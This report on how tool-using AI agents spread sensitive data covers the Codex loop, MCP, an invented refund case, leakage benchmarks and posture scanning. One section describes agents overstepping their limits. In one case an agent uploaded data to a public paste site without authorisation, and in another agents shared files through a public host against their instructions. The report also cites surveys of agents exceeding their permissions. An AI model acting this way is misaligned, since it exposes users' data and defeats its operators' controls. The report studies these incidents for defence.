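# Tracking how data spreads through the actions of tool-using AI agents

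## What a tool-using agent does with data

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action, until the task ends. Much of this work needs private data, such as medical notes, card numbers, passwords or the state of a customer's finances. Once an agent has read such data, it can quote it, reword it or act on it in any later step. Tracking the data means finding out which messages, documents and stored notes now contain it or something made from it, and who can read them.

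Engineers have tracked data through ordinary programs for decades. In those programs, the code determines in advance where each value can go. As Lin, Wu and colleagues point out in *AgentRaft* (2026), an agent's model decides during the run which software to call and what to write into each call, so nobody can work out the data's path from the source code beforehand.

### Once round the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces a piece of software. The agent software first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a few facts about the user's machine and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call,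 and here it requests a command that prints the README. The agent software runs the command, appends the tool call and the file's text to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies to the user without requesting another tool call.

The model's context is all the text it receives at one of these steps. In Codex, each request is independent, so the software resends the whole conversation each time, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A file that the agent opened at its second step is therefore still in the context at its fortieth, even if that step doesn't need it. Each request also sends the file again to the server that runs the model. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user once, and that the earlier messages and tool calls stay in the conversation when the user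 writes again.

A model can handle only so much text in one call. When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the accumulated text with a shorter list of items. An early version had the model write a summary. The current version receives a list that includes an opaque, encrypted item. Either way, a file's original text can drop out of the context while something made from it remains.

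Two features of the loop matter for tracking. First, an agent with access to mail, calendars and documents brings information from different owners into a single context, as Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. Second, the closing message to the user may be a minor part of the agent's output. In Codex, the main product is often the code the agent has written or changed along the way. Someone who reads only the reply ("I added the diagram") learns nothing about the files, emails or stored notes behind it.

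### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A tool is software that the agent can run at the model's request, such as a database query, a web search or a mail sender. It has a name, a description and usually a list of the parameters it accepts. A tool call is one request to a tool, in which the agent sends arguments and receives a result.

Many agents make these calls in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). When its maintainers released a new version in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The sample call in their announcement uses a tool named "search", with the word "otters" as its only argument.

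The Model Context Protocol divides the work between a host, which is the application that runs the agent, and servers, which offer tools. The host keeps a separate connection to each server. Under the protocol's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the information it needs. For example, a parcel company's server should receive a tracking number but not the rest of the chat.

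That separation is incomplete, because the model writes the arguments and can draw on its whole context when it does. If a field accepts free text, the model can put a remark about the customer's finances in it as easily as a tracking number. The loop depends on the model copying data from results into arguments, which becomes a problem when it copies the wrong data. The 2026 version of the protocol, for example, has no sessions, so a server that has to keep track of a shopping basket returns an identifier, and the model includes it in its next call.

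The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that client software show users a tool's inputs before calling the tool, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration", and log tool use for audit. It uses the word "should" for both, which in technical standards marks a recommendation rather than an obligation ("must"), so a product can follow the protocol without doing either.

### A refund in seven steps

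In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer asks for a refund on a damaged delivery and gives the tracking number. The agent can also save notes to a memory, a store outside the context, and retrieve them in later conversations.

| Step | What the agent does | Where the bankruptcy information goes |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Reads the customer's record, which includes a note about a bankruptcy | Into the context |
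| A2 | Reads the carrier's public page | Nowhere new |
| A3 | Queries the carrier's site with only a tracking number, taken from the customer's message | Nowhere new, though it is in the context at the time |
| A4 | Writes a summary of the case, bankruptcy included, into an internal ticket | Into the ticket system |
| A5 | Emails a courier firm that the customer "is in financial difficulty" | Out of the company, in other words |
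| A6 | Saves a note about the customer's solvency to memory | Into storage, in other words again |
| A7 | A week later, in another session, retrieves the note and posts it in a staff channel | Into a new context, then to the channel's members |

Nobody attacked this system. The carrier's page held no hidden instructions, nobody stole a password, and the agent had permission for every call it made. A support agent has to read customer records and write to couriers to do its job. Even A5 could have an innocent explanation, since the agent may have given the courier a reason in order to get the parcel collected without a fee.

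Lin and colleagues report a similar case from a real product, an agent called Pokee. A user asked it to take the date and amount of a payment from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The agent also sent the credit card number and its security code, again with no attacker involved.

### Sources, sinks and the record of a run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a sequence of steps, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each consisting of a tool, its arguments and its result. At each step, the model works from the context, which is everything before that step: the inputs, the outputs and the model's own reasoning text. The trace is the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls, results and stored notes. It is easy to confuse with the context because they share much of the same text, but an investigator has only the trace, which contains only what somebody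 set the system up to record.

A source is an action that brings the tracked data into the context, and a sink is an action that can send data out or store it. If the tracked data is the bankruptcy, A1 is a source and A4, A5 and A6 are sinks. A7 is a source when it retrieves and then a sink when it posts. A3 is also a sink because its arguments leave the company, even though they contain nothing about the bankruptcy.

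Which actions count as sources depends on what one is looking for. Cai and colleagues study attacks, so they define a source as any tool whose result may contain text that an attacker controls. The public web page in A2 would qualify. Lin and colleagues study private data, so their source is the function that first retrieves it, such as a file reader, and their sink is the function that hands data to a third party. Under their definition, tracking starts at A1 and A2 hardly matters. This report follows sensitive data, with or without an attacker, so its usage is closer to that of Lin and colleagues, but it also counts storage as a sink.

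A source can affect a sink in two ways. In explicit propagation, the content of the source appears in the sink, word for word or reworded. A5 is an example, even though the email does not contain the word "bankruptcy". In implicit influence, the source changes which action the agent takes, or how the agent takes it, but its content does not appear in the action. If the agent had asked the courier to waive its fee without giving the reason, the email would have contained nothing about money troubles. The note in the customer's record might still have been why the agent asked, but comparing the note with the email would show no overlap.

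The summary in A4, the phrase in A5 and the note in A6 are all derived data, meaning data produced from other data. Excerpts, translations, totals and inferences are also derived data. Derived data can contain less information than its original or, in the case of an inference, more. "In financial difficulty" is vaguer than "bankrupt", but it also implies a current problem, which the old note may not support.

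Between A6 and A7, the solvency note sits in the memory store for a week as data at rest. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-28*, a copy of a security control from the US standards agency NIST, defines information at rest as information on a system component, such as a disk or a database, that is neither in process nor in transit. Cai and colleagues give an example that follows the same pattern as A6 and A7. An agent stores a confidential revenue forecast, and three days later a second session retrieves it and writes the figures into an operations report. The second session's trace begins with an ordinary memory look-up and, on its own, contains no sign of the document the forecast came from.

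Connecting the two sessions requires provenance, which *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), written for the web standards body W3C, defines as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents and distinguishes a trace, which collects the items of a run, from provenance, which adds the relations between them. A trace of the refund contains the record from A1 and the email from A5. Provenance would add that the phrase in the email came from the note in the record. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating influence as justification, since a false item in memory can cause an action without justifying it.

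### Processing, crossing a boundary, and harm

People use the word "leak" for at least three different events: a system processes data internally, data crosses a boundary and reaches a person or system that should not have it, or somebody suffers harm as a result. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for groups of agents, draws the same distinction.

A1 is processing. A fair criticism of the design is that the agent did not need the bankruptcy note to refund a damaged parcel, and a narrower query would have left it in the database. But an unnecessary read by a system with permission to read is not yet a disclosure. If an outside company runs the model, the record leaves the shop's own machines as soon as it enters the context. Whether this crosses a boundary depends on what the shop and the model company have agreed, and on what the customer was entitled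 to expect. The boundary is a rule about who may have the data, and it does not have to match the edge of anyone's network.

A5 is the clearest crossing of the seven. The courier needs an address and a time, and the customer never asked the agent to discuss money with anybody. A4 and A7 are harder to judge because both stay inside the company. A4 reveals nothing new if only the refund team can open the ticket and that team can already see the customer's record, but it reveals something new if the warehouse reads the tickets too. Shim and colleagues argue that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who asks, why, and what their relationship is to the person concerned, and that no fixed access rule captures this. The sentence in A5, for example, would be proper in a letter to the official who administers the bankruptcy. So even a complete trace cannot show whether a disclosure was appropriate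 unless the investigator also knows who was supposed to have which data.

The shop's trace can't show whether the email to the courier firm harmed the customer, because it stops when the email is sent. A clerk at the firm may delete the email unread, or the firm may put the customer on a list and demand payment in advance for years. Evidence of harm has to come from elsewhere, such as a complaint, a refused delivery or the courier's own files.

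An auditor who counts every read of a sensitive record as a leak will condemn any agent that does useful work, while one who waits for harm will not object to A5 until the customer complains. The crossing is the event that an organisation has some chance of catching in its own records, if it knows where to look. In the refund case, by the end of A7, some version of the bankruptcy is in the customer's record, the ticket, the shop's sent mail, the courier's inbox, the agent's memory and the staff channel. The wording differs between these places, and so do the people who can open them. Tracking the spread therefore means working out who can know about the bankruptcy after A7 and which records would show it.

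## How agents copy, summarise and forward data

The agent's software makes copies of the bankruptcy note beyond the six counted so far, including some at every step, regardless of what the agent writes.

### One read, seven transmissions

Suppose the refund takes eight model calls. Seven of them request a tool (steps A1 to A6, with A3 repeated because the carrier's site timed out), and the eighth produces the reply to the customer. The first call requests the customer's record, so its prompt doesn't contain the record. The agent software then appends the record to the context and resends the whole context with each later call, so a single read sends the bankruptcy note to the model provider seven times. In general, a result that arrives after call *k* of *n* is sent *n* − *k* times.

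That count covers only the original record. Whatever the model writes into a tool call also becomes part of the context and is sent again with each later call. The model writes the ticket summary in the fifth call, so the summary is sent again in calls six, seven and eight. The email to the courier is sent again twice and the memory note once. By then the provider has received thirteen passages about the bankruptcy, seven original and six derived. If the customer replies to say thank you, the next call includes all four texts again.

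A provider that receives the same data seven times keeps no copies if it deletes each request after answering it, but may keep seven if it logs every request in full.

In the usual form of caching, the provider keeps the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt starts with the same text, as successive Codex prompts do. This saves computation, but the agent software still sends the record seven times, and the provider also holds a processed form of it until the cache expires.

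If the provider stores the conversation, the agent software can send only the new items and a reference to the earlier ones. The software then sends the record only once, but the model still processes it in seven calls, and the provider has to keep a copy between them. That copy may outlast the conversation by weeks, so someone who sees only one transmission in the shop's network traffic could easily underestimate the record's exposure.

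Compaction also reduces how many times the software sends the record. If it compacts the context after the fifth call by having the model write a summary, it sends the record five times, in calls two to five and in the request for the summary. Calls six to eight carry only the summary, which may or may not mention the bankruptcy. If the compacted item is encrypted, as in current versions of Codex, the shop cannot read it to find out.

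### Copies outside the prompt

The rest of the inventory lies in other systems, often under the control of other people.

| Copy | How it comes about | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | The model writes data into a query, ticket or email | The tool's operator and any recipient |
| Temporary files | The agent, or a program it runs, saves plans and intermediate results | Whoever runs the machine |
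| Caches | Software keeps results in order to reuse them | The agent's host, the tool's operator or the model provider |
| Logs | Each system records the calls it makes or receives | The operator of each system |
| Stored notes | The agent saves something for later conversations | The memory store, then any session that retrieves the note |
| Messages to other agents | The agent delegates part of the task and adds background | The other agent's context and its model provider |
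| Final answer | The agent replies to the user | The user and anyone the user forwards it to |

Some of these copies result from how a particular model behaves. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of shopping agents on live websites, found that agents running on OpenAI's o4-mini wrote planning files named todo.md to track what the user wanted. Of the three models studied, o4-mini also produced the search queries with the least unnecessary information about the user, so a reviewer who read only the queries would have rated it best and missed the files. Agents running on gpt-4o repeated details such as marital status and health conditions in their running notes for five to ten consecutive steps.

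Tool arguments and logs also often contain sensitive data that the task does not require. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked both in 100 scenarios for each of five models. Depending on the model, such data appeared in the arguments in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and in the logs even more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 74% and 85%. The logs included the model's reasoning, which can include a diagnosis that the model then leaves out of the tool call. So a company that logs everything to catch leaks also creates a store of sensitive data, including some that the agent never sent anywhere.

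### How much of the wording survives

A verbatim copy keeps every character of the original, while an excerpt, such as the card number and security code that the Pokee agent emailed to an auditor, keeps only some of them. An exact search can find both kinds of copy.

A paraphrase expresses the same meaning in different words. In an example from El Yagoubi and colleagues, a model replaced the diagnostic code in a patient's record with the statement that the patient "is being treated for diabetes". Another model wrote that a balance exceeded $50,000 instead of giving the figure, which also loses some precision. A translation can change every word while keeping almost all of the meaning.

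Two totals over many records can together reveal one person's data, even if neither does alone. Suppose Monday's report shows that 41 customers owe a total of £82,000. One customer then closes an account, and Tuesday's report shows that the other 40 owe £79,400. The customer who left owed £2,600. An agent that writes a daily report will produce such pairs without intending to reveal anything.

When an agent writes down an inference, there may be no original to find. For example, an agent that reads about a missed payment, a change of address and a question about instalments might write that the customer will probably default. None of the records contains that statement, and it may be false.

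An agent's action can reveal a fact without containing any of the source's text. Shim and colleagues count confirming or denying a fact, and making selective edits, as disclosure. In one of their examples, somebody asks an agent to clean up a shared page that mixes true and invented records. The agent refuses to delete the true records because they matter, so anyone looking at the page can tell which records are true.

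The amount of harm doesn't follow this order. A verbatim copy in a ticket that only the refund team can open may do no harm, while a refusal to delete one line may confirm a diagnosis to an estranged relative.

### What shopping agents disclose by clicking

Websites routinely record clicks as well as typed text, so researchers can measure what an agent's actions reveal. Roh and colleagues did this on Amazon and eBay with no attacker. The only observer was the site itself, or analytics software that logs what visitors do.

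Each task came with an invented person who had ten attributes, which the researchers sorted by hand into those the purchase required and those it did not. For example, a person with type 2 diabetes who wants cheap glucose test strips has to reveal something about diabetes but need not reveal a divorce. The agent received both kinds of attribute mixed together in a chat history, a forwarded email or a plain request, followed by a shopping task. It could disclose the divorce in text, by typing "glucose test strips for recently divorced women", or through its behaviour, by searching only for test strips and then clicking on a filter for divorce party supplies.

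Thirty people for each of three prompt styles on two sites made 180 tasks. The researchers ran every task with two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, and three OpenAI models, gpt-4o, o3 and o4-mini, for 1,080 runs in all. They used a further model, gpt-4o-mini, to judge each step. They call a disclosure explicit if the unneeded attribute appears word for word in the typed text or in the thing the agent clicks, and implicit if an observer could infer it. For gpt-4o, the explicit disclosures over 90 tasks per row were:

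| Framework and site | By clicks and navigation | In typed text |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use, Amazon | 905 | 182 |
| AutoGen, Amazon | 223 | 4 |
| AutoGen, eBay | 342 | 46 |
| Browser-Use, eBay | 28 | 58 |

The study's headline claim that behaviour discloses five times as much as text matches the first row but is too strong as a general rule. Text discloses more than behaviour in the last row and among the implicit disclosures on Amazon, where Browser-Use with gpt-4o made 325 in typed text and 45 by behaviour. Adding that configuration's explicit and implicit disclosures together gives 950 by behaviour and 507 in text, a ratio of less than two to one. A filter that inspects only typed text would still miss most of these disclosures.

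The counts are also a poor guide to severity. One of the attributes that the researchers classed as unnecessary was a preference for products with Bluetooth, which the shopper had mentioned in the prompt, so an agent that clicks on a Bluetooth filter is arguably doing its job. In the sample of search queries that Roh and colleagues print, all three models left out unneeded health information but included lifestyle preferences, a much milder failure than the divorce example suggests. The rates per action also need caution, because for Browser-Use on eBay with gpt-4o the paper gives 0.016 in one place and 0.304 in another, and only the first fits the 28 disclosures in the table.

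### Why agents overshare in ordinary work

The simplest reason is that nothing in the loop separates what the task needs from the rest of the user's data. Roh and colleagues found no step that did this in either framework before the agent acted. The user's emails and chat history enter the context whole, and the model writes each query with all of it available. It may then treat incidental details as requirements for a helpful result. When a user wanted an office chair for back pain, gpt-4o put premium leather, massage and app connectivity into a single search. When another user had only mentioned scents, o3 searched for cleaning supplies in "lavender or eucalyptus".

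Models also fail to apply privacy norms that they can state correctly. According to Roh and colleagues' summary of two earlier benchmarks, PrivacyLens (493 scenarios) and AgentDAM (246 web tasks), agents disclosed private data during tasks even though the same models correctly answered questions about privacy in isolation. For example, a model can correctly say that a courier should not be told about a customer's bankruptcy and still explain the bankruptcy in an email to the courier, because at that step it is writing to persuade and has not been asked about privacy.

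Telling an agent to be careful offers limited protection. According to Shim and colleagues, PrivacyLens showed that privacy instructions reduce inappropriate disclosure without eliminating it, even in frontier models. When Roh and colleagues told gpt-4o not to use irrelevant information, its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suspect that the instruction drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore. They tested only 13 invented people on one site with one framework, so the result supports little more than testing such instructions before relying on them.

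Removing the unneeded details before the agent starts worked better. Task success rose by up to 17.9 percentage points, and it fell noticeably in only one of twelve combinations of site, prompt style and framework, by 3.3 points. So the extra data was mostly a distraction in these shopping tasks. However, the researchers had already sorted the needed attributes from the unneeded ones by hand, and an agent in a real office doesn't have a list like that.

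More capable models seem to avoid some kinds of oversharing but not others. In typed text on Amazon, o3 made 12 implicit disclosures and gpt-4o made 325, but the two models made almost the same number of explicit disclosures (181 and 182). Roh and colleagues attribute gpt-4o's many implicit disclosures to its being the stronger model, but in their own tests with Browser-Use, o3 was more capable, completing 93% of the tasks to gpt-4o's 74%. All three models date from 2024 or 2025. Roh and colleagues also looked at three commercial products (Brave's AI browsing, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet) and found that privacy protection varied widely between them.

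### Messages between agents

When one agent delegates work to another, it writes a message that the user normally never sees. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation containing no sensitive data, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent for verification.

The AgentLeak benchmark measures how often agents leak private data. It has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task, a set of private fields and a short list of the fields that the task requires. The median scenario has 29 private fields and allows three. Two experts in the relevant profession rated how necessary each field was, and a field made the list only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. Any other private field that appears in a monitored channel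 counts as a leak.

AgentLeak ran the scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Discarding 21 failed runs left 4,979 traces, each containing a single-agent run and a run with a coordinator and a worker on the same scenario. AgentLeak measured only three channels at full scale: final outputs, messages between agents, and shared memory. It can also monitor tool arguments, tool results, logs and stored files.

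| Channel | Share of traces with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three two-agent channels | 68.9% |

With two agents, the final output leaked less, but the system as a whole did not. In 41.7% of all traces, the final output was clean while a message or the shared memory contained data outside the list. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss, but that share is about three in five, because only 68.9% of traces leaked anywhere. Every model leaked more in messages than in final outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with leaks in 3.3% of final outputs and 28.1% of messages, and Mistral Large did worst, with 47.5% and 96.2%.

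Little of this leakage was due to attacks. Half the scenarios contained an attack, but the messages leaked in 69.3% of traces from the benign half, slightly above the overall rate.

The comparison with a single agent is weaker than it looks because the researchers checked only that agent's final output, although a single agent also writes tool arguments and logs, and may keep a memory. The 68.9% and 43.2% figures therefore compare three channels with one. El Yagoubi and colleagues also acknowledge that final-output leaks may have dropped because the coordinator received a more structured version of the task, which alone could have shortened its answers.

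The absolute figures depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, with benign scenarios only, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of attacks, but that is hard to reconcile with the 69.3% they found in their own benign scenarios. In another benign subset, which they used to test defences, final outputs leaked in 48% of cases and internal channels in 31%, the reverse of the usual order. I trust the particular percentages much less than the finding that internal messages often leak even when the final answer does not.

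AgentLeak counts a leak if a coordinator passes a patient's date of birth to a worker inside the same hospital system and the list for that task omits it. El Yagoubi and colleagues say they measure breaches of data minimisation, the legal principle that a system should use no more personal data than its purpose requires. They don't claim that an outsider obtained anything. They partly tested whether workers needed the extra data by masking every field outside the list before it reached a message or the memory. In 120 scenarios, this reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% and task success from 78.6% to 73.9%, so most of the sharing was evidently unnecessary, but some was needed. When they forbade agents to share any sensitive data, in a separate set of 50 scenarios, task success dropped to between 35% and 65%.

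The detector also makes mistakes. For reworded data, it relies on a language model that missed 7.4% of leaks in a test and raised false alarms on 4.8% of harmless passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because of the misses, but false alarms push the rates up, and they are more likely in traces with many passages. They also report that 82% of leaks were reworded, but this is a rough indication at best because it is based on 226 categorised cases, while more than 3,400 traces contained a leak.

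All five models date from 2024, every scenario is in English, and no run had more than two agents. The figures describe that generation of systems, so a company deciding what to do about its current agents would have to repeat the measurements on those agents.

### Two uploads to public websites

In early September 2026, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting incidents in which its models act against their instructions or their users' intentions. No US law required the company to disclose such incidents (Fortune, 2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published two reports that concern the movement of data. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring agents from outside, summarises both.

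In the first case, an agent had already retrieved the correct data to the local machine, but its browser tool could cite only a web address. Without authorisation, the agent uploaded the data to a public paste service, a website that displays whatever text a visitor submits, and so got an address to cite.

In the second case, several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had instructions to use only local files. Because of a technical fault, the agents couldn't open one another's files. They got round this by sharing the spreadsheet through a public website that hosts files for a short time.

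Both uploads were verbatim copies, the easiest kind to recognise, and both crossed a boundary that a person would have noticed at once. Neither task required an outsider to receive anything. In the first case an agent used a public website to create a citation, and in the second, agents used one to share a file. Someone who saw only the finished work might have found nothing wrong with it, and the citation would have looked like good practice.

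Two cases that a company chose to publish can't show how often this happens, but tests by Bühler and colleagues suggest that recent models still do things their tasks don't call for. They ran 77 tasks three times each with OpenAI's Codex software and recent models. Among the tasks that passed all their checks in all three runs, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases. Most unrelated activity doesn't involve sensitive data. When it does involve an upload, deleting the local file afterwards doesn't affect the public copy, and the evidence of who fetched that copy is in the hosting service's logs, if it keeps any.

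## What classification and posture scanning can show

A company that wants to know where its sensitive data has ended up can start by searching its own storage. Posture scanning software periodically searches the company's databases, mailboxes and file stores and records what sensitive data each one holds and who has access to it. Vendors sell this as data security posture management (DSPM). The scanning depends on classification, which assigns stored data to categories such as health record, password or card number.

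### The steps of a scan

The scanner first builds a list of data stores by connecting to the company's cloud accounts, mail system and file-sharing sites with an administrator's credentials. If nobody has connected the scanner to the machine where an agent keeps its memory, it doesn't scan that memory.

Next, the scanner reads the contents. It may read only a sample, because reading everything in a large store is slow and expensive. Sampling works well for learning what kind of data a store holds, but poorly for finding one particular copy. Suppose the online shop from the refund example has 10,000 tickets and the scanner reads 500 at random. If the ticket from step A4 is the only one that mentions a bankruptcy, the scanner has a 5% chance of reading it. If 20 tickets mention one, the scanner has about a 64% chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it does, it can correctly report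 that the ticket system contains insolvency data, but it probably hasn't read the ticket from A4.

The scanner then classifies what it has read and attaches a label, such as "confidential", or suggests one for a person to approve. To map permissions, it collects the access list for each store and works out who each entry lets in. This takes some effort because a folder may be open to a group that contains other groups, or to anyone who has a link. The map should cover software accounts, including the one the agent uses.

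Finally, the scanner scores the risk. A typical score depends on how sensitive the data is, how much of it there is and how many accounts can open it, and rises with each. Vendors choose their own weights, so a score helps staff decide what to fix first but does not give the probability of a leak.

The output describes stores and access rights at the time of the scan but contains no events. An entry might show that the customer database holds 112 records with insolvency notes, and that the refund team and the support agent can read them.

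### Four ways to recognise sensitive data

The most common classifiers look for patterns. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains how they work in Purview, the company's software for managing and protecting business data. Each pattern has a primary element, such as a number in a certain format, and may require supporting evidence nearby. For an Argentine identity number, the primary element is eight digits, separated by periods into groups of two, three and three. Purview reports a match with medium confidence if a keyword such as "DNI", the Spanish abbreviation for the document, appears within 250 characters of the number.

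Some numbers also contain a checksum, a built-in test for typing errors. Microsoft's *Credit card number* requires a card number to have 14 to 19 digits and pass the Luhn test. Starting from the right, this test doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by ten. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, which programmers often use to test payment software, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, totalling 30. Changing any one digit makes the number fail the test.

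However, one in ten arbitrary numbers also passes the checksum. If the shop's courier uses 16-digit tracking numbers, about 1,000 out of every 10,000 will pass. Supporting words help to separate these from real card numbers, but requiring them can mean missing some real ones. In Purview, a high confidence setting gives the fewest false alarms but misses the most real data, and a low setting does the opposite.

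Exact matching looks for the company's own records instead of anything with the right format. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes how the company prepares a table of real values, with up to 100 million rows, and turns each value into a hash, a code that is hard to turn back into the original. The company uploads only the hashes and can refresh them daily. When a document contains something that looks like a US social security number, the software hashes it and checks for the same hash in the table. If it finds a match, it looks nearby for other values from that row, such as surname and date of birth.

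This produces fewer false alarms, but the value that starts a match has to follow a defined pattern, so a name or the word "bankrupt" can't start one. The shop could define a pattern for its tracking numbers and register them. The scanner would recognise the email in A5 as being about this customer, provided the email quotes the number. But it would also recognise every proper email to the courier this way, and the match wouldn't show whether the email discusses money.

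A document fingerprint identifies a standard form. In an example from Microsoft, a company uploads a blank patent template, and the software turns its fixed wording into a hash. The software can then recognise completed copies, which contain all of the template's text. Partial matching allows for changes to the form, and Microsoft gives 50%, 70% and 90% overlap as possible thresholds for low, medium and high confidence. If the shop fingerprinted the standard court notice of a bankruptcy, it could find completed notices in its files. A two-sentence summary of the notice would contain too little of the form's wording to match, even at 50%.

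Trained classifiers use machine learning to recognise data by its meaning, according to Microsoft's *Classify data using sensitive information types*. Somebody still has to choose the category and supply examples. A classifier trained on notes about insolvent customers might recognise "in financial difficulty", which a list of bankruptcy terms would miss. It might also flag a news article about a struggling courier firm. The shop would need to test the classifier on its own documents to learn how often that happens.

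### The refund, as a scanner would record it

Suppose the shop scans its systems every Sunday night with patterns and keyword lists. The refund happens on a Tuesday, and the agent posts its note in the staff channel (A7) the following Tuesday. The scan on the Sunday in between shows the bankruptcy as follows.

| Place | Result of the Sunday scan |
|---|---|
| Customer database | A match on "bankruptcy", with a list of accounts that can read the record |
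| Ticket system | A match, if the scanner reads that ticket |
| Sent mail | No match for "in financial difficulty" |
| Agent's memory | Probably no match because the note is reworded, and no entry at all if the scanner isn't connected to the store |
| Courier's inbox | No entry, since it belongs to another company |
| Staff channel | No match, because the agent has not posted yet |

At most, the scan finds the bankruptcy mentioned in both the database and the ticket. That doesn't show that the agent carried the information from one to the other. A clerk could have typed the ticket after a phone call, or the ticket could have been written before the database note.

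Comparing successive scans shows a little about how data moved. If the ticket system had no insolvency data last Sunday and has some this Sunday, a person or program added it during the week. Knowing the location and the seven-day window is a reasonable start for an investigation, but the comparison doesn't show where the data came from or who or what added it. If the scanner reads only a sample of tickets, the difference may mean only that it read different tickets each time.

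### How copies escape the scan

Some copies exist only between scans. A weekly scan has roughly a 1% chance (2 hours out of 168) of catching a temporary file that lasts two hours. It could miss the planning files that shopping agents wrote in Roh and colleagues' study if the software deletes them after each task. Hourly scans would catch a two-hour file but cost much more. They would still miss any copies in the model provider's logs or in the agent's context, which a scanner of stored files can't open.

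Scanners miss reworded copies even when the copies stay in place for years. The courier email will remain in the shop's sent mail, and the keyword list will miss it in every Sunday scan. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Unified Data Security Report* (2026) reports that 9% of organisations can reliably recognise sensitive data after it has been modified. The organisations assessed themselves, and Netskope, which promotes the survey on its website, sells data protection software and so benefits from a low figure. Methods that compare texts by meaning can do better than a keyword list, but they need a source text to compare with.

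A scanner can also classify every item correctly and miss what the items reveal together. The two daily debt totals that disclosed one customer's balance contained no name or account number, so each would pass as harmless. Purview's patterns can detect some combinations, such as a date of birth near a social security number, but only when both appear within a short distance in the same document. They would miss the combination if an agent put the number in one ticket and the date in another. The recipient may also have the missing information. If the email in A5 gives a tracking number instead of a name, the shop's scanner finds no named person in it, but the courier can look up the name and address in its own system.

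Labels can get lost when an agent creates something new from a labelled document. A label normally applies only to the document it is attached to, so when an agent reads a confidential file and writes a ticket about it, the ticket starts without a label unless some mechanism copies the file's label over. The next scan may label the ticket if it still contains recognisable terms. Scans therefore tend to catch close copies but miss paraphrases and inferences, which a reader has no other easy way to connect with the original.

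A permission list shows who could open a store, and the last mistake is to read it as a list of who did. If 300 employees can open the ticket from A4, anywhere from none to all of them may have read it. Finding out who did requires a record of reads. The list can also omit people who could learn the data elsewhere. After A7, everyone in the staff channel can learn about the bankruptcy, including people whose accounts have never had access to the customer database.

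### What a scan is good for

A permission map is still useful before an agent starts work, because it shows the limit of what the agent can open. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, shows users only company data that they already have permission to view, as John reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026). That often includes far more than anyone intended, because employees accumulate access through sites open to the whole company, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft lists such oversharing among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

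An employee who had permission to open a file about planned redundancies used to be unlikely to find it among a million others. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security software for agents, told John that workplace permission systems relied on this friction and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He has a product to sell, but the argument doesn't depend on his word. Employees never read everything their permissions allowed. An agent can search every file in seconds, so its permissions are a closer estimate of what might end up in its context.

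Bargury also said that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey that Zenity commissioned, reports that 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their intended permissions, and that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Neither figure measures how much sensitive data moved. An agent that opens the redundancy file may exceed its intended permissions while staying within those its account actually has. A posture scan lists the actual permissions, so it can reveal this gap in advance if somebody has written down what the agent was supposed to reach.

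Scans can also find files left behind after they were needed, such as exported spreadsheets, old reports, forgotten backups and agents' working files. If a shopping agent's planning file survives the task, it may sit in a folder for months, so a weekly scan has many chances to find it. The company can delete these files or restrict access before another agent reads them. It can also hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery.

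Tracking during a run also depends on this earlier work. Software can follow a label from the customer's record to an outgoing email only if the record already has one, and few companies could label millions of files by hand. Classification errors carry through the rest of the system. If the scanner missed the bankruptcy note, a tracker that relies on its labels will treat the note as ordinary text from the first step.

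### When Copilot ignored the labels

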